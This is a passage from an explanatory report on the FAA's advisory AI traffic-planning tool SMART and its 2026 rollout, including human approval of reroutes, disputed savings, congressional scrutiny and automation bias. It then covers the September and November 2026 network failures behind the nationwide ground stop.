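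SMART draws on about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing. Staffing matters because a sector's capacity depends on who is at work. A facility that is two controllers short on a Friday evening may have to combine sectors, and a good forecast would allow for that. The tool therefore plans traffic around the existing shortage.

Officials have given very different accounts of how far ahead SMART can predict conditions. The plan in June was to predict them up to six months in advance, starting with airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to Flying's *FAA’s AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*. No software can predict where thunderstorms will be six months ahead, but it can detect that airlines have scheduled more evening departures than a runway can handle. A few hours ahead, it can also use the weather forecast.

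Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gave a shorter lead time but made a bolder claim. According to AeroXplorer's *The US Is Building an AI Brain for Its Skies*, he said a controller would get a notice an hour and a half or two hours before a conflict, instead of 15 minutes before, that a slight change to one aircraft's path could prevent it.

Software could plausibly predict an hour and a half ahead that a sector will be crowded, but not that two particular aircraft will come too close. An airliner flying at 450 knots covers 675 nautical miles in that time. It will be 13.5 miles from its predicted position if its speed over the ground differs from the forecast by 2 percent, and nearly 38 miles away if it takes off five minutes late. En route controllers usually keep aircraft 5 miles apart, so a warning about one pair would be mostly guesswork. A forecast that 40 aircraft will enter a sector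 with room for 30 is less sensitive to such errors, because some flights will be early and others late.

Bedford said that all three vendors had built digital twins, which are computer models of the airspace, and that these showed how the airspace works "at about a 96% confidence level". It is unclear what the 96 percent measures. A model might place nearly every flight correctly on a clear day and do much worse in a storm, when planners need it most. The FAA coordinates up to 50,000 flights a day, so if the figure means that predictions fail for one flight in 25, they would fail for up to 2,000 flights a day.

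### One flight around a storm

Suppose a flight is due to leave Washington's Reagan National Airport for Atlanta at 4 p.m. This hypothetical example follows the steps that the FAA and news reports describe.

At noon the forecast shows thunderstorms over the western Carolinas. SMART combines the forecast with the afternoon's other planned flights and the staffing at each facility, and predicts that too many aircraft will fly through a gap in the storms at about 5 p.m. It recommends a route farther west for the Atlanta flight.

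An FAA specialist at the SMART center in Washington reviews the recommendation and sends it to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia. The Command Center passes it to the facilities responsible for the affected airspace, and their managers decide whether to act on it (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*).

The recommendation then goes to the airline, which can also accept or decline it (Hurt, 2026, *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool*). The airline's dispatcher, who plans the flight and follows its progress, has to check that the aircraft will carry enough fuel for the new route. If the dispatcher accepts, the pilots receive the route as part of an ordinary clearance before they leave the gate, and they may never learn that software suggested it.

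Once the flight is airborne, SMART does not help separate it from other traffic. If another aircraft gets in its way over Virginia, a controller turns one of them, as before.

### Who has authority over a reroute

SMART proposes a route, but the route takes effect only after people at several organizations agree to it. By every published account, if one of them does nothing, the flight keeps its original route. SMART is therefore advisory automation, with less authority than Time Based Flow Management, older software that sets crossing times controllers must meet unless they arrange an exception.

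Reports differ about who at the local facility decides whether to accept a recommendation. Hurt writes that local controllers can choose to accept it, while Ryan and Pope, both reporting the FAA's November statement, say local managers decide. Managers are more likely to make that decision, since the plan is made hours ahead.

Controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft, so they can turn one away from a storm or another aircraft, whatever route the managers approved. It is less clear what a controller can do when managers have agreed to send ten extra flights through an already busy sector. In October members of Congress asked the FAA whether controllers could override a recommendation after their managers had accepted it.

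If SMART fails, planners can return to their earlier tools and controllers can keep separating aircraft. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, calls it a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems. FMDS will be harder to do without once the Command Center depends on it and has retired the older flow system. A failure could then leave planners with telephones and crude measures such as ground stops.

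The FAA could give SMART more authority with little visible change. For example, reroutes could take effect unless a local manager declined them within 15 minutes. The same people would be involved, but a reroute would go ahead if the manager was too busy to respond.

### The first 180 reroutes

The FAA began using SMART on September 21 for flights at Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. In its November 10 statement, the agency credited the tool with a part in 180 reroutes, which on average had made each flight 10 minutes shorter and cut its fuel use by almost 80 gallons. That comes to 30 hours of flying and about 14,400 gallons, with an average of fewer than four reroutes a day.

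Pope reports that the 180 flights were all in the Washington area. Rebecca Guy, the FAA's chief technology officer, told Hurt the national figure was more than 200. On November 4, 29 Delta flights in Atlanta accepted reroutes around bad weather, according to the airline, and one reroute saved an hour. Adding those 29 to the 180 gives 209, so a single day in Atlanta may account for most of the reroutes outside Washington.

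The savings are hard to interpret because nobody flew the original routes. The FAA has to compare each flight with an estimate of how long it would otherwise have taken, and that estimate may not account for improvements that people would have made to the route anyway. Traffic managers and dispatchers were rerouting flights around storms long before SMART. If they would have found the same route half an hour later, the FAA's average overstates what the tool saved.

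The average also covers only the rerouted flights, so it leaves out any effect on other aircraft, such as those already in the sector that received the extra traffic. People chose which recommendations to accept, presumably favoring those that looked most useful, so the next thousand reroutes might save less on average.

The FAA could settle much of this with a comparison group. It could randomly withhold half of the recommendations its specialists had approved, let planners handle those flights in the usual way, and compare the two groups. If flight times and delays had a standard deviation of 30 minutes, about 140 flights in each group would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real saving of 10 minutes. The FAA could have gathered that many in about 11 weeks at its early pace, within the 90 days it had planned for its evaluation. Withholding a reroute would delay some passengers by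 a few minutes but would not endanger them.

Whether the contract pays for itself depends mostly on how often people use the tool. Assuming a minute of flying costs an airline roughly $100, a reroute that saves ten minutes is worth $1,000. SMART would need about 73,000 successful reroutes a year, or 200 a day, to match the contract's yearly cost. That is far above the early average, but FAA facilities in the Atlanta area accepted 50 recommendations in one day. The calculation ignores the value of FMDS and the delays that better scheduling might prevent, so the break-even number is probably lower.

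### Nationwide after 50 days

Bedford had said that a 90-day test would come before any wider rollout, according to Raw Story's *Mass airline 'freak out' revealed after Trump FAA's spiffy new tool* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. Counted from September 21, the 90 days would have ended on December 20. But the FAA extended SMART to the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October, and on November 10, after 50 days, it announced the extension to all 22 en route centers, by its own count. At the launch, *Panic as Trump admin rolls out ‘actually insane’ flight tool* (Willis, 2026) had reported that nationwide deployment was due by 2028.

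The FAA can argue that it took little risk, because a human must still approve every recommendation and the agency can stop issuing them at any time. Extending an advisory tool is much easier to reverse than replacing a radar or a voice switch.

Until November 10, most of the country's centers were working without SMART, so the FAA could still have compared delays there with delays in the regions that had it. This would have been weaker evidence than a randomized trial because the regions differ in weather and traffic, but it would have cost almost nothing.

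Fifty days in autumn also can't show how well the tool performs during summer thunderstorms. Traffic managers in New York use a much simpler aid, which colors each departure route red, yellow or green according to how badly the weather is likely to affect it. Its developers spent years adjusting when the colors should change. SMART makes far more complicated recommendations, so the FAA should expect to keep correcting it long after December 20.

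### What airlines and the union wanted to know

The airlines had met almost weekly with the FAA for about three months before the launch. According to Politico, days before SMART went live they still did not know whether they could opt out, whether they had to train staff, or whether controllers would use it. They feared the FAA would use it to cancel or reschedule flights to relieve bottlenecks. They were less alarmed after officials told them that the first use would be limited.

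Many of the same companies publicly support SMART. Chris Sununu, the head of Airlines for America, welcomed the contract in June and said people had talked about such a program for decades. Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, praised the early results in Atlanta and wanted to work with the FAA to expand the tool.

These positions are consistent, because an airline has little to lose from a shorter route that it can decline but could lose a lot from software that moves its 5 p.m. departure to 5:40. Bedford's larger ambition is to coordinate schedules before flights depart, and the FAA's fact sheet says that airlines and the agency will "agree on" routes and departure times. If airlines were ever required to agree, SMART would take over some of their decisions well before it took over any from controllers.

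Alaska Airlines has used Air Space Intelligence's software for its own flights. Its dispatchers were skeptical at first but came to accept it as a decision aid, Bret Peyton of the airline said in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). This is encouraging evidence that experienced dispatchers find the advice useful, but weaker evidence that the software would work nationally. An airline chooses routes for its own aircraft, while the FAA has to balance competing airlines' interests and can overload a sector by giving them all the same good advice.

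NATCA, the controllers' union, says the FAA did not consult it on SMART's design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). Even the engineers who planned to eliminate sector controllers in the 1980s met with a team of working controllers. Controllers would know, for example, which sectors look empty on a map but are hard to work because aircraft are climbing and descending through them. Other labor unions have warned that the modernization must not diminish human jobs, Hurt reports.

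### The letters from Congress

SMART came into use when people were already worried about the FAA's technology. In March 2026, an Air Canada Express jet landing at LaGuardia struck a firefighting vehicle that had clearance to cross the runway, killing both pilots and injuring dozens of people. The airport's runway safety system gave no alert. SMART could not have prevented the collision, since it plans traffic hours ahead and does not monitor vehicles on runways.

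The rollout also began in the region where a midair collision killed 67 people in January 2025. The day after the launch, Representative Don Beyer of Virginia demanded that the FAA stop using his constituents as "guinea pigs", according to Common Dreams' *'FAA Should Not Use My Constituents as Guinea Pigs'* (2026).

On October 9, more than two dozen lawmakers asked Duffy and Bedford to pause SMART until they had answered a long list of questions. The lawmakers asked whether the FAA had formally decided that the tool was ready for service, whether it had completed its usual safety risk assessment, and whether it had skipped any steps to meet the launch date. They had heard that some frontline workers learned of SMART only days before the launch or not at all. They also asked what training staff had received, how the FAA would record rejected recommendations, and what results would make the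 90-day evaluation a success.

The lawmakers also raised a White House budget office rule that treats AI in "traffic control systems" as high-impact. Agencies must test such AI before use, have someone independent review its risks, and train its operators. Planners' decisions determine how much traffic reaches controllers, so the FAA would be wise to do the tests even though it could argue that SMART isn't high-impact because it only advises planners.

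Four days later, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked GAO to review the tool. They worried that SMART might interfere with controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information", according to Johnsson (2026), in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*. Hallucination usually means a chatbot making things up. Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI", and news reports describe it as predictive analytics, so it seems more likely to make a bad forecast than to invent information. The lawmakers had asked which AI models the tool uses, and an answer would help settle this.

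The FAA's November 10 announcement did not address the questions about testing and training. Twenty-four House Democrats led by Rick Larsen wrote again on November 24. They asked what data the FAA had used to validate SMART and what would keep air traffic control reliable if the tool failed. They also cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns, and they asked for answers by November 30.

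The FAA declined to comment on that letter and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly, according to *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. It has answered some points elsewhere, saying that its specialists validate the recommendations and that controllers have the final say. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA has also ruled out SMART as a cause of a nationwide ground stop on November 13 because the tool does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system.

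These answers support the FAA's claim that SMART cannot steer an aircraft, but they don't show that its recommendations are good, or that the people who approve them have the time and training to notice a bad one.

### Would overworked staff defer to it?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations. A person may accept bad advice because a computer gave it, or miss a problem because the computer did not flag it. The October letter warned that decades of research had found this tendency, particularly among overworked people.

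On November 4, FAA facilities in the Atlanta area accepted 50 of SMART's 58 recommendations, or 86 percent, according to Delta. That rate is consistent with a good tool and careful reviewers, but also with reviewers who approve nearly everything. If eight of the 58 recommendations were bad, careful managers would have rejected exactly those eight, while managers who accepted the same share without looking closely would have let about seven of them through.

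If reviewing each recommendation properly takes three minutes, reviewing 58 of them takes nearly three hours, and on a stormy day many will arrive when the facility is busiest. Accepting one without checking takes a few seconds. A manager who rejects a recommendation may also have to explain the decision later if the flight is delayed, while nobody is likely to ask about an accepted one that turned out to be mediocre.

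Local managers, traffic planners and dispatchers will usually review SMART's advice, rather than the radar controllers, who are the most worn down by overtime. These reviewers have hours to decide, compared with 40 seconds for a conflict alert, so automation bias is less dangerous here than it would be in separation. If they all approve a poor route, the likely result is wasted fuel or an overloaded sector, and a controller still keeps the aircraft apart.

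A single wrong weather forecast could lead SMART to make dozens of recommendations with the same mistake. Fifty aircraft might then arrive in airspace that the software had predicted would be clear, which could overload the sector and make it unsafe. Local managers might miss the problem because each mainly sees how a reroute affects one facility. Several layers of approval give little protection if everyone relies on the same forecast, so the specialists in Washington should check it against a source that SMART does not use.

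The FAA could measure the bias by giving traffic managers simulated quiet and busy days, including some recommendations that experts know to be poor, and counting how many of those the managers reject. If they caught nine out of ten on quiet days but only four out of ten on busy ones, the human check would be weakest in the conditions SMART is meant for.

### Does planning traffic save controllers' work?

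Bedford said in June that SMART and FMDS would ease controllers' workload. They probably can at times, because a controller with 12 aircraft spread evenly over half an hour has an easier job than one who gets all 12 in ten minutes.

But easing the work does not necessarily reduce the number of people needed. A sector needs a controller whether it is half full or nearly full. SMART would save staff only if it lowered traffic peaks enough for a facility to open fewer positions. Suppose part of a center needs 12 controllers between 5 and 7 p.m. and 11 for the rest of the evening. If better planning reduces the peak need to 11, the facility can roster one fewer controller.

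If a facility needs one fewer controller every busy day, its staffing target falls by about two under the FAA's current staffing factor of 1.87. By the FAA finance office's method, the national shortage was 548 controllers in 2025. To eliminate it, SMART would have to reduce the number of controllers needed each day by about 300, or nearly one at every facility in the country. Many of those facilities are small towers that already run with a minimum crew, so smoother traffic would not reduce the number of controllers they need.

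The tool would also add some work. The FAA needs specialists to staff the SMART center, and people at the Command Center and local facilities have to review each recommendation. If the agency recruits experienced controllers for these jobs, it will worsen its controller shortage.

Any spare capacity may not last either. In its fact sheet, the FAA promises room for new airlines, cargo operators, air taxis and other new kinds of aircraft. If the agency uses the gaps SMART finds to add flights, controllers will end up as busy as before. Adding flights could be a good use of the airspace, but the same capacity can't also relieve controllers.

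The tool can do little about the main problem at Newark. The airport is limited to 72 flights an hour partly because Area C is short of certified controllers, and planning better routes does not add any. According to Rose (2026), in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*, critics said when the program launched that it would not solve the bigger problems in air traffic control.

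### From a shortage to machines that separate aircraft

Those who want machines to take over separating aircraft can make a serious case. If the FAA is short of people to do that work, software that plans flow automates the wrong task. By the union's measure, hiring will not close the gap before the 2030s, and a large share of trainees never qualify. In the meantime, passengers lose flights and controllers work six-day weeks. Software does not get tired on a midnight shift. In the Überlingen collision of 2002, the pilots would apparently have been safer if the automatic command had overridden the controller's instruction.

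The controller shortage is a good reason to want software that separates aircraft, but only testing can show whether it is safe. SMART's record doesn't show this, because suggesting a shorter route to Atlanta is a different problem from deciding which of two converging aircraft should turn. Experiments on automated separation have not yet shown that people could recover when it fails.

The timing is also poor, because developing and testing the software would occupy experienced controllers while the FAA is short of them. If this work took ten years, the benefits would begin in the late 2030s, when the hiring drive may have closed much of the gap. A case for automated separation in that period should therefore rest on safety or capacity, and staffing in 2026 is weak evidence about either.

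A controller shortage also leaves fewer people to take over if the software fails, so the FAA would be giving software more responsibility at the facilities least able to manage without it.

Automated separation might still be possible in some airspace. The most promising place to start might be at high altitude in the middle of the night, when a sector may hold so few aircraft that one controller could take over all of them unaided. Midnight shifts are also among the most tiring for controllers. But few controllers work then, and someone would still have to be there and awake, so even a successful trial would do little for the places with the worst shortages, such as Area C on a busy afternoon.

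## September to November 2026: failures during the rebuilding

By the end of summer 2026, the FAA had replaced nearly two-thirds of its copper lines. Its network then failed twice in eight weeks. On Monday, September 21, a failure at the Philadelphia TRACON disrupted flights across the Northeast. On Friday, November 13, an equipment installation in Arkansas caused trouble at every en route center, and the government stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours.

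### Two faults at once in the Northeast

In September, the facility that handles Newark's approaches lost its main and backup lines at the same time. Williams (2026), in *Outdated FAA systems blamed for flight disruptions*, attributed the disruption to an equipment failure and a severed fiber-optic cable. Each fault probably disabled one of the lines.

Newark's data had traveled over two separate fiber paths since July 2025, but a cut cable can take hours to repair, leaving the facility with only one line in the meantime. As a hypothetical example, suppose the country has 2,000 pairs of lines, and each pair has a cable cut every five years that takes ten hours to fix. If the other line in each pair fails once a year, both lines in some pair will be down together about once every two years. The FAA has thousands of connections, so it should expect even unlikely coincidences occasionally.

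Counts of the affected flights differ. PBS News' *Air traffic control calamity disrupts hundreds of U.S. flights* (2026), an Associated Press story from the day after the failure, put the number in the hundreds. Williams wrote a day later that airlines had delayed or canceled thousands of flights, a count that may include delays that spread to other airports.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the disruption reinforced his request for another $20 billion. The equipment failure may strengthen his case, but the cut cable doesn't, because new fiber is just as easy to sever.

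The FAA began using SMART on the same day. Neither reported fault involved it, because SMART does not carry radar or radio data. Officials blamed outdated systems for the disruption, not new BNATCS equipment.

### November 13: one installation and 22 centers

The FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure, the network that connects air traffic control facilities and carries their data, failed in November. The contractor L3Harris has run it since 2002, according to TechSpot's *Two routers that couldn't work together disrupted 18,000 US flights* (2026).

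On December 1, FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee how the failure began, as reported in NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). An L3Harris technician tried and failed to install new communications equipment in El Dorado, Arkansas, on October 21, and returned on November 13. A fault had made the main fiber line he was connecting to unstable, so the new device would not configure properly, and he forced the change through. That set off a chain reaction on a backup copper line, which flooded the network with messages.

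The FAA counted about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds (Burke, 2026, *L3Harris Technologies*). Duffy said the newer routers kept working while old Cisco equipment was overwhelmed. The FAA was still replacing about 2,000 Cisco routers built between 2001 and 2006 (Burke, 2026, *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation*).

Earlier that afternoon the FAA had stopped flights to Chicago's O'Hare and Midway airports because of an equipment outage, according to ABC News' *FAA issues rare nationwide ground stop; no indication of 'nefarious attack'* (2026). The outage may have been an early sign of the same failure. The nationwide order lasted four hours and 25 minutes, from 3:54 p.m. to 8:19 p.m. Eastern time, and the problem affected all 22 centers, according to CircleID's *FAA Nationwide Ground Stop Raises Concerns Over Aging Telecommunications Infrastructure*. It was the second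 and longest nationwide ground stop since September 11, 2001.

Airlines canceled nearly 8,000 flights that Friday and delayed more than 8,500, according to figures from the tracking site FlightAware in AiSeek's *FAA nationwide ground stop disrupts thousands of flights after communications failure* (2026), which summarizes other outlets' reporting. Burke's count, which includes the aftermath, was nearly 10,000 cancellations. Rosenberg (2026), in *Duffy, Facing Skeptical Lawmakers, Defends $50B Request for Air Traffic Control*, gave a combined total of more than 20,000 cancellations and delays. For comparison, the largest airlines canceled about 7,100 flights for staffing reasons in six days of the 2025 government shutdown.

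### Stopping departures and landing the rest

More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the order came. The centers' radar and communications data had become unstable, and facilities were getting inconsistent information. According to Mitchell (2026), in *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic*, the FAA did not yet know the cause, only that the system was overloaded and that lives would be at risk if it failed.

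Duffy decided to stop departures, according to Bedford, and no software ordered the stop. Bedford recalled Duffy telling the team, "If you're not 100% that it's safe, do what you need to do."

The aircraft already flying continued to their destinations or diverted to other airports. John Nance, an aviation commentator for ABC News, said pilots have a flight plan to follow in such an emergency, so controllers can predict where each aircraft will go. Controllers still had to guide them all to a landing using radar they could not fully trust.

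The ground stop made that job easier as the evening went on, because each landing left controllers with fewer aircraft to handle. Divided evenly among the centers, 3,500 aircraft would be about 160 each. In the 1980s, AERA's designers wanted aircraft to circle after a center failed, so that controllers could deal with them one at a time. Stopping departures relieves controllers more slowly, but it needs no stored clearances and works even when nobody knows what has gone wrong.

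A ground stop would not be enough in a sudden and total loss of radar and radio, because it does not separate aircraft that are already close together. In the first Newark blackout of 2025, some controllers could not reach their pilots at all for about 30 seconds. In November 2026 the network was degraded for hours, but enough of it apparently still worked for controllers to bring the traffic down.

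*Union says don't forget controllers in air traffic revamp* (Hurt, 2026) quotes NATCA's president as saying, "When the equipment fails, the air traffic controllers never do." The union is right that the country depended on controllers that evening, but "never" is too strong, because controllers make mistakes and can't direct pilots they can't reach.

Technicians restored the network by reducing the load on the old equipment. Officials expected airline schedules to recover fully by the end of Sunday, November 15, according to Scripps News' *FAA says air travel is safe as airlines clear backlog* (2026).

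### Was SMART or new equipment involved?

SMART did not cause the ground stop. The FAA has ruled it out, and Duffy, Bedford and L3Harris all trace the failure to network equipment. People suspected SMART because the FAA had announced SMART's nationwide expansion three days earlier, and Raw Story's *Shock as national plane grounding comes after union left out* (2026) mentioned the new AI tool on the afternoon of the failure.

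The trouble began when the technician installed new equipment. Accounts differ on whether that equipment was part of BNATCS. The day after the failure, Bedford called the router replacements "ordinary course-of-business stuff", and AiSeek reports that he described them as separate from the $12.5 billion program. But NPR describes the Arkansas installation as part of the FAA's modernization. L3Harris also said that a recent change from copper to fiber had made the problem worse, and replacing copper is one of the main parts of BNATCS. The rebuilding therefore contributed to the failure, even if the money for the new device came from another budget.

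Officials found no sign of a cyberattack, but Duffy still asked the FBI to send agents to the L3Harris laboratory in Florida where the company was examining the equipment.

### Who was to blame?

The explanations changed over the following weeks, and those giving them mostly blamed somebody else. The FAA technicians' union also gave an account, as did HPE, which owns Juniper, the maker of the new device.

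| Who | When | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| FAA technicians' union | November 14 | The contractor updated two routers in the middle of the day without the union's technicians |
| Duffy | November 16 | A new router flooded the network, and old Cisco equipment could not cope |
| L3Harris | November 30 | Two types of router were incompatible, and a copper-to-fiber upgrade compounded the problem |
| HPE | December 1 | Its device worked exactly as L3Harris had configured it |
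| Bedford | December 1 | A bad installation and configuration exposed a design flaw |
| Duffy | December 2 | L3Harris configured the equipment wrongly and monitored the network poorly, and the FAA supervised it too little |

Most of these statements can be true together. HPE's device may have worked as configured, and the configuration may have been wrong for a network full of old routers. An unnamed source told Burke that L3Harris should have turned off a broadcasting feature on the device. HPE also denied making the router that needs the software change L3Harris has requested, which leaves Cisco as the likely maker.

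It is harder to tell whether L3Harris should have found the problem beforehand. The company said it had done years of testing, and 68 similar devices had gone in without trouble. But 68 successes don't rule out a failure rate that would be far too high for a national network. Even if each installation had a 4 percent chance of causing a failure, there would still be about a 1 in 16 chance of all 68 succeeding.

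Bedford said the flood required three elements to combine at once. The unstable fiber line, the forced installation and the old routers would fit that description. A laboratory test with a healthy fiber line might have missed the problem. A good test would break the main line during the installation and check whether the backup stayed up. The FAA had reason to run such tests, because the Newark blackouts of 2025 also became serious when a backup line overloaded.

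The technicians' union said in PASS (2026) that FAA employees have historically assessed the risk of contractors' maintenance and coordinated the work, and that its members took no part in the upgrade that led to the ground stop. The union has an interest in more work for its members, but forcing through a change on a Friday afternoon without such a risk assessment is hard to justify. The second Newark blackout came at 3:55 a.m. and disrupted few flights, so doing the same work at night, even without an assessment, would probably have spared many passengers.

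### Warnings from both directions

Records that news organizations examined after the ground stop contain two different kinds of warnings. CBS News' *Before air travel meltdown, federal transportation officials received years of questions* (2026) found that government watchdogs had long warned of technical failures in decrepit equipment. Audits had also criticized billions of dollars in no-bid contracts that ran late. These warnings were mostly about the agency modernizing too slowly and managing its contractors badly.

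Terpstra's Scripps News investigation, *In its rush to upgrade air traffic control* (2026), found warnings from the months before the failure that the FAA was moving too fast and coordinating too little. GAO had made a similar criticism in September, when it found that the agency had not linked its thousands of project schedules.

The FAA had told GAO that the program was going largely to plan. After the ground stop, its leaders defended the pace but accepted part of the criticism. Duffy told a Senate subcommittee on December 2, "We have to go safe, but we have to go fast." He agreed with Senator Tammy Duckworth, the subcommittee's leading Democrat, that safety must come before speed.

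### Old equipment or hurried replacement?

Duffy argues that old equipment failed and the FAA must replace it faster. The flood overwhelmed the old routers, and technicians restored service by reducing the load on them. Bedford told the House that the FAA had a similar outage in November 2010, long before the current program. He has also said the agency spends $1 billion a year maintaining its 1980s telephone network.

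The other interpretation is that hurried replacement creates failures of its own. The old routers were working until a technician forced through a change nearby. The contractor did the work in the middle of the day, and Duffy himself said the monitoring was inadequate. Similarly, the January 2023 ground stop began when contract workers mistakenly deleted critical files. People working on the system, rather than worn-out parts, caused both failures.

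The 2023 case also shows that contractors can cause a nationwide failure without any rush to modernize. Haste may not explain the mistake in Arkansas either. L3Harris waited 23 days between the two attempts, which should have been long enough to find out why the first one failed. Poor supervision may have mattered more than the deadline.

A fault in one Arkansas city probably affected the whole country because the routers were old, and it happened that Friday because of the installation. Replacing the routers faster would shorten the time the FAA has to run old and new equipment together, but it would not reduce the number of installations, each of which can go wrong.

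Bedford said the FAA had converted 3,700 lines from copper to fiber and had 1,500 left. If one in every 3,700 conversions causes a nationwide failure, the chance of at least one more in the remaining 1,500 is about 1 in 3. If better planning and supervision halved the failure rate, that chance would fall by about 15 percentage points. Even if they delayed the work by six months, they would reduce the overall risk unless the old network had at least a 1 in 7 chance of causing a nationwide stop by itself in those six months. That seems unlikely, because wear alone has not caused a nationwide stop since L3Harris took over the network in 2002.

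This estimate is crude because it rests on a single failure whose cause the FAA says it has fixed. It also leaves out regional failures like Newark's, which aging lines cause more often. Still, it suggests that the FAA can accept some delay to make the remaining installations safer. It could keep working quickly at sites where a fault can't spread and take more time over those connected to the old routers.

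### What the FAA and Congress have done since

L3Harris and the FAA suspended installation of the Juniper devices on November 17. Bedford said they had mitigated the flaw and were searching the network for others, and he promised closer surveillance of L3Harris. Duffy told the Senate that the FAA's oversight had been "not to the level we should have", according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026).

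After that hearing, Duffy asked the Department of Transportation's inspector general to investigate whether L3Harris had broken its contract or misrepresented facts. L3Harris welcomed the investigation but disputed Duffy's claim that it had not provided test logs.

The administration also raised its funding request from $30 billion to $50.1 billion within days of the ground stop. When Representative Jesús García asked why the figure had grown by $20 billion in five days, Bedford replied that the answer was "above my pay grade". Duckworth herself estimated the cost at $48 billion, so the total may be reasonable, but she objected that the request was a letter only a page and a half long. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said the department had spent its existing money well but opposed paying for airport terminals, which would reportedly take about $10 billion of the new money.

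Bedford said his agency's most urgent need is $10 billion for a new software platform and secure digital architecture, which he argued could prevent outages like November's. The digital architecture might help if it keeps a local fault from spreading. The platform would replace the software on controllers' screens. That software did not cause the flood, and its replacement would still depend on the network for its data.

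Duckworth also asked about President Trump's remark that he had told Duffy to spend "as little as you can" on the current system until the new one is ready. Duffy said Trump meant to avoid half-measures. Cutting maintenance too far would be dangerous because controllers will rely on the old equipment until the FAA replaces it, and in some places the old equipment is also the backup for the new.

Duffy agreed to give Congress a more detailed cost breakdown and a master schedule, much as GAO had recommended in September. Representative Rick Larsen, who is in line to lead the House transportation committee in the new Congress, supports modernization but told Bedford the agency was asking for more than it could manage.

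The FAA will also need people who can check contractors' work. Its workforce plan from May 2026 calls for at least 750 more certified technicians by 2030, but PASS says the agency has made little progress in hiring them. Duffy told Duckworth that people with the right skills are hard to find. Until the FAA finds them, it will have to rely heavily on L3Harris to check the company's own installations.
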